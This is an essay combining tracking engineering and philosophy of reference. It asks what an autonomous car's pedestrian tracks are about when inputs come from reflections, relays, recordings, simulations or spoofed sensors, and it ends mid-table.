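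Data association is the step where the system decides which measurements come from which tracked object. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes a similar task in human vision, the "correspondence problem" of linking separate glimpses to a single object. Psychologists think the visual system keeps an "object file" for each of a few objects and adds new information to it. A track is roughly the car's version of an object file.

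### From three sensors to one prediction

The sensors rarely measure at the same instant. At 50 kilometres per hour the car travels about 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a radar echo that is 50 milliseconds old places a stationary pedestrian 0.7 metres too far away unless the software corrects for the car's movement. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues, 2026) corrects for both the car's forward motion and its turning. It also corrects for the object's movement, using the change in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. Each radar point is shifted by that speed multiplied by the delay. Radar can't measure sideways speed this way, so someone crossing the road stays slightly out of place.

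The measurements also need a common set of coordinates, such as metres ahead of the car and metres to its left. Sensors differ in what they measure precisely. A camera measures direction well but distance only indirectly. The radar that Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021) used for *The Radar Ghost Dataset* can separate objects whose distances from it differ by 15 centimetres, but its angular resolution is 1.8 degrees, so objects 20 metres away need to be about 63 centimetres apart sideways.

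The tracker then predicts where each object should be now. Xu and colleagues assume an object keeps its last estimated velocity and use a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with new measurements according to how uncertain each is. Each prediction adds uncertainty to the estimate, which each new measurement then reduces.

### Two measurements for one pedestrian

Suppose the tracker predicts that the woman is at (20.0, 0), where the coordinates are metres ahead and metres to the left. The LiDAR then returns two person-sized clusters of points, A at (20.4, 0.3) and B at (19.2, 0.9). If a person produces only one cluster per scan, at least one of these comes from something other than the woman.

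Gating discards measurements that are too far from the prediction. For each measurement the tracker computes

d² = vᵀS⁻¹v

where v is the measurement minus the prediction, and S is the covariance of v. S describes how large v is likely to be in each direction if the measurement really is the woman's, so it includes both the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise of the sensor. If the variance is 0.25 m² on each axis and the errors on the two axes are independent, d² is just the squared distance divided by 0.25:

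- For A, v = (0.4, 0.3) and d² = (0.16 + 0.09)/0.25 = 1.0.
- For B, v = (−0.8, 0.9) and d² = (0.64 + 0.81)/0.25 = 5.8.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99% of measurements of the woman will have a d² below 9.21. A gate at this value is a circle about 1.5 metres in radius, and both A and B are inside it. If the sensor measured distance more accurately than direction, the gate would be an ellipse. With variances of 0.04 m² forwards and 0.49 m² sideways, for example, A would have a d² of 4.2 and B a d² of 17.7, so the tracker would discard B.

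Trackers handle the remaining measurements differently. Nearest-neighbour assignment gives the track the measurement with the smallest d², which is A. When there are several tracks, a greedy version makes the closest match first and then repeats this with the remaining tracks and measurements, while the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of matches with the lowest total distance.

Probabilistic data association uses both measurements, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one. The weights are proportional to exp(−d²/2), which is 0.607 for A and 0.055 for B. If we ignore clutter and missed detections, A gets about 92% of the weight and B about 8%.

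Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps a separate version of the track for each possibility and waits for later measurements to decide between them.

The table shows the result when the prediction and the sensor each contribute half of the variance in S, so the Kalman filter moves the estimate halfway to the measurement.

| Method | Measurements used | Position after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | A | (20.20, 0.15) |
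| Probabilistic association | 92% A, 8% B | (20.15, 0.17) |
| Multiple hypotheses | A in one version, B in the other | (20.20, 0.15) with 92%; (19.60, 0.45) with 8% |

Later evidence can make a less likely version of the track the most likely one. Suppose nobody moves, the variances stay the same and the next scan contains only one cluster, at (19.0, 0.9). That cluster is much closer to the second version than to the first, so the second version's probability rises from 8% to about 62%. But with two candidates in every scan, there would be 1,024 versions after ten scans, so the tracker has to drop the unlikely ones.

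### Whom the track is about

The 92% is the tracker's estimate of how likely it is that A came from the woman. It doesn't mean the track is 92% about whoever produced A. If the woman stepped sideways and produced B, while her twin stepped into view and produced A, then A is the wrong measurement no matter how high its weight is.

In the simpler case, A comes from the woman and B from the twin. The nearest-neighbour track then contains information only from the woman. The probabilistic track also contains a little from the twin. Because B lies farther to the side, it supplies about a fifth of the sideways correction rather than 8%. The track is still about the woman, rather than both women or neither, because she has supplied nearly all of its information. The twin makes it slightly inaccurate.

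The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a rule of this kind for names in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), which most discussions of proper names still cite (Sainsbury 2025). He was criticising Kripke's view, which traces a name back to its introduction. In his counterexample, "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it, and it became the name of the island (*Evans*, University of Washington course handout). Evans explained this by proposing that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island. A source can be dominant even if much of what people believe about it is false.

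Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Application*, ask whom their credit-scoring program's output is about if some of the information in the network doesn't apply to the person we take it to describe. They doubt that Kripke's theory works well here and turn to mental files, which are stores of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. A track is a simple file of this kind, with an identity number instead of a name.

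Evans's rule gives a fairly definite answer when a track's measurements start coming from a different person. Suppose the track has followed the woman for several seconds and then takes all its measurements from her twin. Each update keeps half of the old position estimate, so the twin's share of it is 50% after one scan, 75% after two and about 94% after four. At ten scans a second, the position comes almost entirely from the twin within half a second. Other estimates may change more slowly. If each update gives the new height measurement a weight of only 5%, the woman remains the main source of the height estimate for 13 scans. Because the twins are the same height, that estimate might not change at all, so we could find its source only by tracing the measurements.

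The whole track may have no single dominant source during those 13 scans. Evans left "dominant source" vague, according to the University of Washington. I don't think this is a serious problem for cars, since the vagueness lasts about a second and we can ask about each estimate separately. For braking, the source of the position estimate matters most.

A more serious objection is that a tracker's function is to follow one individual, so after the changeover the track could still be about the woman who started it and misrepresent her position. But if the track follows the twin for the next ten minutes, every estimate in that time would be an error about someone the car has left behind. Evans's rule lets us say that the track is now about the twin, while still counting the changeover as a failure of the tracker.

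### Learned fusion without assignments

We can trace a tracker's measurements only if it assigns them to objects, and many recent systems do not. In the approach Xu and colleagues describe, a learned vector called a query represents each tracked object. In every frame, the query draws on features from the whole scene, and the network uses the result to update the object's box. *FutrTrack* (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) combines boxes from existing detectors with overhead features that merge several cameras and a LiDAR, and it needs no explicit motion model. It scored 74.7 on aMOTA, a standard measure of overall tracking accuracy, on the nuScenes driving benchmark's test set, but we can't tell from this score which object's signals produced a particular box.

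To find the referent in such a system, engineers can again move objects, or remove them, and observe the output. The probabilistic tracker is a useful test case because we already know how it works. Removing A from the scan shifts the updated position by about 60 centimetres and removing B shifts it by about 6 centimetres, which agrees with the weights.

The weights don't show how the updated position would change if the objects moved. If A moves 10 centimetres to the left, the updated position moves about 5 centimetres to the left. If B moves the same distance to the left, the updated position moves about half a centimetre to the right, because B's weight falls as it gets farther from the prediction and the track relies more on A. The track therefore depends on both objects, but only its dependence on A has the matching counterfactual pattern that Lewis required for seeing.

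With a learned tracker, the same experiment needs more care. Deleting the woman's pixels and LiDAR points leaves a hole that no real street contains, and the network may respond to the hole. It is better to replace her with the background she was hiding, or to record the scene again without her. The engineers should also decide how much of the past to change. Removing her from only the current frame tests whether she is the track's current source, while removing her from the whole recording tests whether she has contributed to it at all. If the track switched to the twin two frames ago, the first change might have no effect, but the second could still change the query, because the query carries information forward from earlier frames.

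Changes to the background, such as removing a zebra crossing or switching off a street lamp, might also make the box disappear. The box isn't about either object unless it also moves when that object moves.

### Swapped identities

An identity switch occurs when a tracker gives an object a new identity number or another object's number. Xu and colleagues gave three trackers the same detections and compared them on the validation set of MAN TruckScenes, which contains recordings from trucks in rain, fog and darkness as well as in good conditions.

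| Tracker | Correct matches | Identity switches | Switches per 1,000 correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 37,149 | 7,278 | 196 |
| MCTrack | 33,636 | 5,325 | 158 |
| RadarMOT | 42,717 | 3,716 | 87 |

RadarMOT is Xu and colleagues' own system. These rates are probably much higher than a car would have when tracking a pedestrian on a quiet street, because the dataset has only two annotated frames per second and 40% of the annotated objects move faster than 20 metres per second. Those objects travel more than 10 metres between frames.

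The benchmark counts a track as correct if its centre is within 2 metres of the centre of a real object, regardless of which object produced the track's measurements. A and B are only 1.3 metres apart, so a track could count as the woman's even if all its measurements came from the twin. Identity-switch figures are therefore a good guide only when objects are far apart, although most people would expect confusion to happen when they are close together.

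After a switch, the track is usually about the new person and misrepresents her past. In one of Evans's cases, a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves a town, and fifty years later the elders mistake a newly arrived hermit for him. They can describe the hermit well as he is now, but they are wrong about who he is. Similarly, the car's track may correctly place someone 20 metres ahead but wrongly record that she was waiting at the kerb two seconds ago.

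The estimated velocity can be wrong for both women. If the twins stand still 1.3 metres apart and the track jumps from one to the other in a tenth of a second, the change in measured position corresponds to a speed of 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter. The Kalman filter smooths out part of this jump, but the remaining error could still lead the braking software to predict that someone will run into the road.

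### Merged and misbound objects

When two people walk close together, a probabilistic tracker may give their measurements equal weight. If one is half a metre to the left of the predicted position and the other is half a metre to the right, the corrections cancel and the estimate stays between them, where there is nobody. Two separate tracks can also drift into the same place this way, which engineers call coalescence.

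Earlier measurements sometimes determine whom a merged track is about. If the track has followed the woman for several seconds and her twin has only just joined her, the woman is still the dominant source of everything in it except perhaps the latest position. If the twins came into range together and have contributed equally from the start, neither is dominant, and the track fails to refer to either of them even though it contains information about both.

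Different *kinds* of information can also come from different objects. In *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent*, Barkasi and Openshaw imagine a steel ball bearing rolling down a table behind a curtain, while a rubber ball painted to look like steel rolls in front of the curtain. You hear the bearing speed up, but your senses bind the sound to the silent rubber ball, so you experience that ball as speeding up.

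Barkasi and Openshaw argue that your sensory systems have opened a single object file, since they treat the sight and the sound as coming from one thing. That file can successfully represent the ball or the bearing, but not both. Since you see the ball and hear the bearing, Barkasi and Openshaw conclude that you perceive at least one object that your sensory systems don't represent.

One reply is that the file refers to one of the two objects, but it is indeterminate which. Barkasi and Openshaw answer that you would then perceive only one of them, whichever it was, when in fact you perceive both. Their answer relies on the claim that you hear the bearing, which they defend in stages. You can hear the bearing when it rolls in plain view, you can still hear it after someone draws the curtain, and adding a silent ball in front shouldn't stop you from hearing it.

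A car could bind its inputs wrongly in the same way. Suppose the woman is standing still, and a jogger is running towards the car at 3 metres per second behind a canvas fence that blocks the camera and the LiDAR but not the radar. If the tracker assigns the jogger's echoes to the woman's track, the track would describe a pedestrian 20 metres ahead who is approaching at 3 metres per second, with the position and label coming from the woman and the speed from the jogger.

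The woman is the source of nearly everything in the car's track, so the track is about her, though it misrepresents her speed. Barkasi and Openshaw's claim that object representation is fragile, because misbinding quickly breaks reference, therefore seems too strong for the car. Their argument does apply to the jogger. The car receives usable information about him, but none of its states refers to him. Whether the car perceives him in their sense is a further question, since they are discussing conscious experience.

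They also consider whether the mind might put the sight and the sound into two linked files. To show this in people, psychologists would have to find some difference in behaviour between two linked files and one shared file, but engineers can check a system's code. Some systems keep separate camera and radar tracks and record links between them. In such a system, the radar track is about the jogger, the camera track is about the woman, and only the link is wrong. If the tracker later removes the link, it still has an accurate estimate of each person. A system that merges the measurements immediately would have to start a new estimate of the jogger.

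### Ghosts from reflections

A false object in a track may come from a real person's echo reflected off another surface. The waves of a typical car radar are about 4 millimetres long, and many walls, parked cars and guard rails are smooth enough at this scale to act as mirrors. Kraus and colleagues classify the resulting "ghosts" by the number of bounces and by whether the last bounce is off the person or the reflecting surface.

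Suppose a wall runs parallel to the road, 5 metres to the left of both the car and the woman. The woman's mirror image is then at (20, 10), which is 22.4 metres from the car. The radar calculates distance from half the total path length and direction from the path's last segment.

| Path of the signal | Apparent distance | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Car, woman, car | 20.0 m | straight ahead |
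| Car, wall, woman, car | 21.2 m | straight ahead |
| Car, woman, wall, car | 21.2 m | 27° to the left |
| Car, wall, woman, wall, car | 22.4 m | 27° to the left |

*RISE* (2025) uses the same pattern in reverse. It identifies a person's ghosts indoors by their distances and directions and relates them to the surfaces that caused them.

The ghost at 21.2 metres straight ahead has a d² of about 5.6 from the prediction in the example, so it is inside the gate and could pull the woman's track backwards. That would make her estimated position less accurate, but all the information would still come from her. The ghosts to the left are far outside the gate, and the tracker may start a new track for them.

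I think this new track is also about the woman. She is a solid object in the road, and the track depends on her systematically. If she steps towards the wall, the ghost at (20, 10) approaches it from the other side. The track misrepresents her position, and the system is wrong to treat it as a second person. Kraus and colleagues mention that engineers can use such reflections to detect people around corners. Software that knows where the wall is can calculate the woman's true position from the ghost, which would be hard to explain if the echo had nothing to do with her. A tester may still count the ghost as a false positive, because there is nobody to brake for behind the wall.

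Some ghost targets have more than one source. According to *DoGFlow* (2025), overlapping direct and reflected signals can distort each other, producing ghost targets or contradictory speeds for points on the same object. If signals from several objects combine into a false target and no one signal dominates, the track does not refer to any object.

Adding sensors doesn't always remove false objects. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) reports that, in one case, a false radar object led to a false person in the combined tracker. In another frame, the system correctly did not match a car from the camera with a nearby false radar object, because the car's features were more similar to those of a different radar object. Comparing appearance can therefore prevent some mistakes that matching by distance alone would allow.

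LiDAR produces ghosts too, especially near glass. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara et al., 2026) measured how often a standard detector mistook ghost reflections for pedestrians. The rates were 75.8% and 67.9% with two ordinary ways of processing the laser signal, and 1.34% after a network used the full shape of each returning pulse to remove ghosts. The test set was small, with 102 frames and 239 objects. The researchers recorded it around glass buildings, so the rates apply when a ghost is present and don't measure how often a car would meet one.

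### Tracks without measurements

If the woman walks behind a parked van, the tracker can continue her track from predictions alone. The track's position no longer depends on where she is, so the car isn't detecting her at that moment. But the track is still about her because its information came from her. Human object files can also persist after an object disappears from view. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe the "tunnel effect", in which people may still see a single object when something passes behind a screen and comes out with a different colour, or even as a different kind of thing.

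If she stops behind the van or gets into it while the track keeps moving at her old speed, the track misrepresents her position, but it still refers to her.

If the variance in S grows by 0.05 m² per scan, it triples from 0.25 to 0.75 m² in ten scans, and the radius of the 99% gate grows from 1.5 to 2.6 metres. When measurements resume, a stranger who emerges from behind the van is therefore more likely to fall inside the gate and take over the track.

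Xu and colleagues reduce the time that a track must rely on predictions alone. When the detector misses an object, their tracker looks for radar points inside a slightly enlarged box around the predicted position, with speeds that match the prediction. If it finds enough, it counts the object as seen and updates the track. With this step, correct matches rose from 33,948 to 38,446, but identity switches also rose, from 5,157 to 6,378. Switches fell to 3,716 only after they added a check that compares tracks and detections forwards and backwards in time.

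The rise in switches isn't surprising, because the tracker accepts points that agree with its prediction, so their agreement is weak evidence that they come from the right object. Any gate has this weakness to some extent, and an attacker who can guess the prediction could exploit it. A track that began with lens flare on an empty road might also pick up a few stray echoes and survive longer than it should. Those echoes wouldn't make it a track of the lamp post or parked car that produced them unless it went on to follow one of those objects.

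## Judging inputs relayed by mirrors, cameras, screens and recordings

A wall that sends the car a false radar echo is a relay, which means anything that passes a signal on from a scene to the sensor. Mirrors, video links and recordings are relays too. Three questions help to decide what a relayed input is about:

- Does the input still depend on the original scene? A mirror image changes when the pedestrian steps aside, but a photograph only shows where she stood when someone took it.
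- Does the system assign the right position and time to what it detects?
- Is the relay itself an object that the system should represent?

A relayed input is usually about the person it depends on. The system is right about that person if it gets her position and the time right. Systems often get the position wrong because they don't represent the mirror, camera, screen or recording that relayed the input.

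### A pedestrian in a shop window

The car approaches a T-junction with a shop window directly facing it, 12 metres ahead. A pedestrian stands 8 metres ahead and 12 metres to the left. A parked van hides her from the camera, but her reflection shows in the glass. A flat mirror puts an image as far behind the glass as the object is in front, so the reflection appears 16 metres ahead and 12 metres to the left. That is 20 metres from the car, but she is only 14.4 metres away. A LiDAR beam that bounced off the glass would give the same false position, because it travels 15 metres to the window and another 5 to her.

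If a pedestrian reflected in a shop window steps a metre to the left, so does her reflection. The car's detection is therefore about her, just as Grice's spectator sees the reflected pillar, but the car wrongly places her inside the shop.

Matthen, in *Some Principles of Ephemeral Vision*, describes a similar split in human vision. When you look in a mirror, you seem to see an image behind the glass, and you can attend to it and point at it. But the image causes nothing, since the light comes from your face. This seldom fools anyone, because reflections look like reflections, and they look that way partly because we can see the mirror. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* mentions a time in the late-evening gloom when someone close by turned out to be the author's own reflection, in glass the author couldn't see. A car that never represents glass can never use the mirror as a cue.

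Mizrahi (2018), in *Mirrors and Misleading Appearances*, argues that mirrors mislead us without making us misperceive anything, because they are transparent media that we see through. This fits the detector's box, which correctly marks where the woman appears in the image, but not the track, which places a pedestrian 16 metres ahead when she is 8 metres ahead.

As with a radar ghost, software that represents the reflecting surface can correct the track. If p is the apparent position, m is any point on the glass and n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, the true position is

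q = p − 2((p − m)·n)n

Here the image is 4 metres beyond the glass, so the correction moves it back by 8 metres, from 16 to 8.

Experiments have shown that mirrors can cause unsafe driving when a system makes no such correction. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to mislead a Kia Soul fitted with a roof-type LiDAR and running the open-source driving software Autoware, and the detection errors led to unsafe planning and control. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes real-vehicle experiments in which a roadside mirror sent a car's laser beams back to the car. The LiDAR registered an obstacle where there was none, and the car braked. On a causal account, that detection was about the car itself. The reflection would also have seemed to approach fast, because a car's image in a mirror facing it approaches at twice the car's speed.

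Every laser return in these experiments was a genuine measurement of how long the light had travelled, so Bouferroum and colleagues built a filter that looks for the mirror. It finds large flat surfaces and checks for points that appear to lie behind them, where an opaque surface would block any direct beam. It also checks whether those points are dim, because the light reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects 80% of the light each time, only 64% remains after both reflections. On nine real recordings, the filter removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the others. In simulated attacks without the filter, the car stopped for the phantom every time.

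Removing the points prevents false braking but also discards information. If the points are a reflection of a pedestrian behind a van, the car would do better to correct their position than to remove them.

### What a live video link leaves out

A remote operator who watches the car's camera feed on a monitor seems to see the woman in the road. Whether the operator really sees her is part of a dispute about photographs. In *Transparent Pictures*, Walton (1984) argued that photographs are transparent, meaning that we literally see the photographed things through them. On this view, we see our dead relatives when we look at old family photographs.

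Walton's case rests on similarities between photographs and ordinary sight. If your ancestor had smiled, the photograph would have looked different, whatever anyone believed. A portrait also depends on the sitter, but only through what the painter thinks she looks like. The critic Edwin Martin objected that footprints depend on people just as mechanically, yet nobody sees a walker through a footprint. So mechanical dependence can't be enough. Walton replied in *Looking Again through Photographs* that independence from human action is one restriction among several.

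A different objection is that photographs don't tell the viewer where the object is relative to her. Walton answered an early version of it with the example of a carnation seen through a long series of mirrors. The viewer has no idea where the carnation is but still sees it. In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin agree and revise the objection to require only that the process carry information about the object's location relative to the viewer, whether or not she knows that location. A mirror carries this information because its image changes if the object moves relative to the viewer. If you carry a photograph of your grandmother across the room, her direction from you changes but the photograph stays the same. Cohen and Meskin apply this to live video too. Someone could move the monitor 20 feet on a longer cable without changing the picture, so on their view the operator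 does not see the woman.

In *Transparency and Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Nanay requires only that at least one way of moving would continuously change the viewer's view of the object. An operator whose headset moves the car's camera might meet this condition.

*Some Photographic Images Are Transparent* (Moon, 2018) rejects the spatial condition. If a mirror moves away from you and you follow at twice its speed, its image of a stationary object stays the same while your distance from the object changes. Moon thinks that we find mirrors informative about location mainly because we know where the mirror is, and that a photograph would be just as informative if we knew where the camera was.

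For a car, both sides have a point. The camera is bolted to the car, so the operator's picture gives good information about where the woman is relative to the car. It gives none about where she is relative to the control room, but the operator doesn't need that to steer the car.

A roadside camera that sends its picture to passing cars causes more trouble. If it has the same lens as the car's camera and is 5 metres from the woman, her image is 340 pixels tall. A car that treated the picture as its own would place her 5 metres ahead when she is actually 20 metres ahead. The detection would still be about her, since it changes when she moves. To locate her, the car also needs the roadside camera's position and direction, which the picture alone doesn't provide.

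A live link differs in this respect from the dummy on a rail that copies a woman next door. Moon discusses a nearly identical case, a wax figure that copies a person's movements in real time. He denies that we literally see the person through the figure, because he holds that an image must be "empty", with nothing at its apparent location that we could interact with. The dummy is a solid object in front of the car, so the car should represent the dummy. When a video file arrives over a network, there is no comparable object in view of the car's sensors.

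### How much a delay matters

If the operator's picture arrives 300 milliseconds late, a woman crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second appears 0.45 metres behind her present position. The car's own movement produces a much larger error. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 4.2 metres in that time, so when the picture shows her 20 metres ahead, she is less than 16 metres ahead.

| Delay | Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s | Car at 50 km/h |
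|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.15 m | 1.4 m |
| 300 ms | 0.45 m | 4.2 m |
| 1 second | 1.5 m | 13.9 m |
| 1 minute | 90 m | 833 m |

Walton saw no point between an instant image and an old photograph at which seeing stops, since we speak of watching a star explode through a telescope even though it exploded millions of years ago. Matthen replies that the star gives us an illusion, because we seem to see it as it is now. Moon accepts that delayed seeing is a kind of seeing, but argues that ordinary seeing happens in real time, since with a delay of only one minute you would see an approaching car after it had hit you.

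Delay does not change which pedestrian a picture is about. It makes the system wrong about her only if the system treats an old position as current. A car that can tolerate a position error of half a metre can ignore her walking during a delay of up to about 330 milliseconds, but can ignore its own motion for only 36 milliseconds. Engineers can therefore set a limit on delay without deciding when a relayed image no longer counts as seeing her.

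A time stamp also changes what the system represents. "She was there 300 milliseconds ago" can be exactly right when "she is there" is wrong. The software can then estimate her present position by adding 0.45 metres in the direction she was walking. This estimate is still a prediction, and it will be wrong if she stopped just as the camera took the picture, because she will still be at the uncorrected position.

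### Genuine satellite signals and a false position

A satellite navigation receiver calculates distances from signal delays, so a relay can falsify its position without altering any message. The receiver compares when each satellite sent its signal with when the signal arrived. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so it uses at least four satellites to solve for three coordinates and the clock error.

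Imagine a garage with an antenna on the roof and equipment that rebroadcasts the satellite signals indoors, so that engineers can test cars there. For each satellite, a car in the garage measures

distance from the satellite to the roof antenna + d + c × clock error

where c is the speed of light and d is the extra path from the roof to the car, including any delay in the equipment. Since d is the same for every satellite, the receiver can't distinguish it from an error in its clock. It therefore computes the position of the roof antenna. If d is equivalent to 60 metres, the receiver merely concludes that its clock is off by another 0.2 microseconds. When the car drives across the garage, the clock estimate changes and the computed position doesn't.

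All the signals come from real satellites and contain the right information, much like the LiDAR returns from the roadside mirror. The error can occur without an attacker, though an attacker could also rebroadcast the signals on purpose or transmit counterfeit ones.

The position fix is about the car, and it misrepresents where the car is. A fix is meant to give the location of its own receiver, just as the word "here" picks out the speaker's location no matter what caused the speaker to say it. Moving the roof antenna would change the fix and moving the car would not, which is the test we used to decide that a detection was about the woman and not the lamp. That test would make the fix an accurate report of the antenna's position, but it applies to detections, which pick out something the car has sensed, and not to position fixes.

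### Posters and billboards

A bus with a life-size poster of a pedestrian on its side stops 10 metres ahead of a car. The poster depends only on how the woman who posed for it looked that day, so nothing in the car's image changes if she takes a step now. The figure does move in the image when the bus moves.

On Walton's view, a passer-by literally sees the model in the poster, but the car's detector is meant to find people in the road. The poster is the object in the road, and it controls where the detection's box goes. So the detection is about the poster and misrepresents it as a pedestrian, as with the mannequin. A second label, "picture of a person", would let the car classify the poster correctly and still avoid the bus.

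Matthen argues that we don't see depicted objects as having any location relative to us. A painted man an inch tall doesn't look 30 metres away, although a real man whose image was that small would. He doesn't get nearer in the usual way as we walk up to the canvas, and walking sideways doesn't reveal his other side.

A car can use similar evidence. The figure's feet are above the road, so software that assumes they touch it reports a taller person farther away, the same mistake as with the dummy on the wall. Here too, the image grows faster as the car approaches than a person at the reported distance would, and the LiDAR detects a flat surface at 10 metres.

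Pedestrian detectors can mistake images and reflections of people for real pedestrians. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) labels posters and reflections in shop windows as a separate class, but it reports that clothes, depictions and reflections were still among the main sources of its best detector's false positives. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) recommends checking whether a supposed pedestrian is on the ground and comparing successive frames, since a reflection may disappear from one to the next. Comparing frames helps less with posters, because they don't disappear in the same way.

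A system can recognise a picture as a picture and still misjudge it. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) asked the vision-language model GPT-4o to find unusual things in driving scenes. GPT-4o correctly described a billboard showing a stop sign as a billboard, but classed it as normal, calling it a useful safety reminder. The paper lists this as a failure. Other software in the same car might mistake the picture for a real stop sign and brake.

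### Replaying a recording

Engineers often test driving software by feeding it sensor data recorded on an earlier drive. If Tuesday's recording includes the woman, the resulting track is about her, because she is the source of nearly all its information. It isn't about the computer that stores the file, just as an ordinary track isn't about the camera.

The track's accuracy depends on which time the software assigns to it. If the software uses the recorded time stamps, it can correctly represent that she was 20 metres ahead at three o'clock on Tuesday. If it uses the present time, it wrongly represents her as in front of the car now, when the car may be in a workshop. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* reaches a similar conclusion about an augmented-reality viewer that shows old films of someone's late grandmother in the room and adjusts them as the wearer moves. The wearer would see her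 as an object but wouldn't see her walk across the room, because she isn't walking there now.

If the recording is instead played on a screen by the road, the car's camera films a solid object whose distance the LiDAR can measure. The screen is like the poster, except that the figure on it moves, and the car misrepresents part of the screen as a pedestrian. Detections from the same footage can therefore refer to different things, depending on whether the footage replaces the sensor's input or appears in front of the sensor.

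A replay also can't respond to the car. If the new software brakes earlier than Tuesday's did, the recorded woman keeps getting closer at the old rate. From then on, the recording no longer shows what the software would have encountered.

### Simulated and generated pedestrians

A simulator does respond to what the software does. When the software brakes, the simulator draws the next image from farther back than it otherwise would have. If an engineer moves the simulated woman a metre to the right, the detector's box follows her. The input depends in detail on a set of coordinates in the simulator's memory.

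But the detection is supposed to pick out a solid thing in a road, and neither the road nor the woman exists. For a detector trained on real streets, it is best to say that the detection fails to refer to anything. Testers can still score it as correct within the simulation, just as readers can correctly say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Someone who counts virtual objects as real could say instead that the detection refers to a data structure, but the detection would then be wrong about almost everything, including that structure's size and location.

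Generated video usually lacks even those coordinates. Given a written prompt, a model can produce a street scene with a woman in it, using patterns it learned from footage of very many people. None of those people is the dominant source of the woman in the video, so a detection of her refers to nobody. Walton's contrast between photographs and paintings doesn't help here, because the process can be entirely mechanical and still not lead back to any individual.

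Some generators extend a real clip. If the clip shows a woman, the continuation can remain about her for a while, just as a track can remain about her when it runs on predictions after she walks behind a van. Her appearance in the continuation still comes from the woman who was filmed, but the generator has invented her movements.

### The first frame from a live camera

A company trains a detector only on photographs from the web, then connects it to the car's camera. In the first frame, the woman causes a detection, and its box would have been elsewhere if she had stood elsewhere. The detection is about her, even though training never involved her, because what a detection is about depends on what the system encounters on that occasion. Training affects which property the detection attributes to her.

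Web photographs can teach a detector about people, since people caused the photographs, though the earlier doubts about CLIP apply if training only matched pictures to captions. But Cohen and Meskin call photographs "spatially agnostic informants" because they show what things look like but not where they are relative to the viewer. A woman who spans 85 pixels is 20 metres away if the picture was taken with the car's lens, and 40 metres away if the lens had twice the focal length. The detector may therefore correctly attribute "pedestrian" to her without having any state that represents her as 20 metres ahead now. To represent that, the car needs its own camera calibration and clock.

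A detector trained only in a simulator has never received any information about people. During training, its states tracked simulated figures, so a strict selection theory implies that it represents the woman as a simulated figure. The engineers would object that they used the figures as a means of finding people, and Neander's rule favours the end over the means. However, the error score would have fallen just as far if nobody had planned to put the detector in a car. Until someone tests it on real streets, it is safest to say that the detector represents a property that the figures and the woman share, such as a human shape. Once engineers keep or discard versions according to how well they find real people, the detector's selection history includes people.

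A detector may not work on both real and simulated images. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* reports that the object detector OWLv2 often found things that weren't there in images from the driving simulator CARLA, especially traffic signs and street lights. The paper suggests training the detector further on the simulator's images, or using real images instead. A detector trained in a simulator may likewise fail on real streets, and a high score in simulation is little evidence that it won't.

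## Judging spoofed and manipulated inputs

Spoofing means deliberately producing a sensor input that would normally come from something that isn't there. An attacker can spoof a car's sensor by changing an object in the road, the light on its way to the sensor, the signal inside the sensor, or the data it outputs. Where the attacker intervenes determines which links in the normal causal chain still work.

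### Where the attacker intervenes

Altering an object leaves the rest of the causal chain from object to detection intact. If vandals put stickers on a stop sign and the detector labels it a give-way sign, the sign still causes the image, and moving the sign still moves the detection's box. The detection is therefore about the sign but misrepresents its type. A decoy dummy left in the road is the same kind of case as the mannequin at the kerb.

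*Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (Buckner 2020) describes an experiment in which a female researcher wore specially patterned glasses. A face-recognition network identified her as a male colleague 88% of the time. On a causal account, these outputs are about her and misidentify her as him. If an output were about whoever fits it best, it would be about the colleague, and there would be no mistake.

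An attacker can also change what happens between the object and the sensor, for example by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto a parked van. The van's surface reflects the light, so the detection is about the lit part of the van, as with the poster on the bus. If the attacker instead shines the same pattern straight into the lens, no surface in the street reflects it, so the detection is about nothing, as with lens flare, even if the light on the chip is identical. Mirrors also change the light's path, and *Seeing is Deceiving* used them both to hide real obstacles and to add false ones. When an obstacle is hidden, the missing detection isn't a state about that obstacle, but a report that the road is clear is false.

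Attacks on a sensor often make its output no longer depend on the scene. A roadside transmitter can send laser pulses that a LiDAR registers as echoes of its own pulses. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated manipulating a LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference, which requires no false light. Counterfeit satellite signals can make a navigation receiver compute a position the attacker chooses. As with rebroadcast signals, the computed position is still about the car but misrepresents where it is.

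Finally, an attacker can change the data after the sensor records it, by altering pixels or substituting another video. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also lists an attack called DejaVu, which desynchronizes the inputs to a fused detector. The combined input can then be wrong even if every measurement is genuine.

The table compares a crude causal theory of reference with the best-fit theory. It leaves out selection theories, which mainly determine which property the detector attributes. These attacks don't change that property because they happen after the detector's training.

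| Manipulation | Does the state depend on the scene? | Crude causal theory: about | Best-fit theory: about | Most plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | yes | the sign | a real give-way sign, if one is near | misrepresents the sign |
| Pedestrian projected onto a van | partly | the van or the projector | a real pedestrian, if one is near | misrepresents part of the van |
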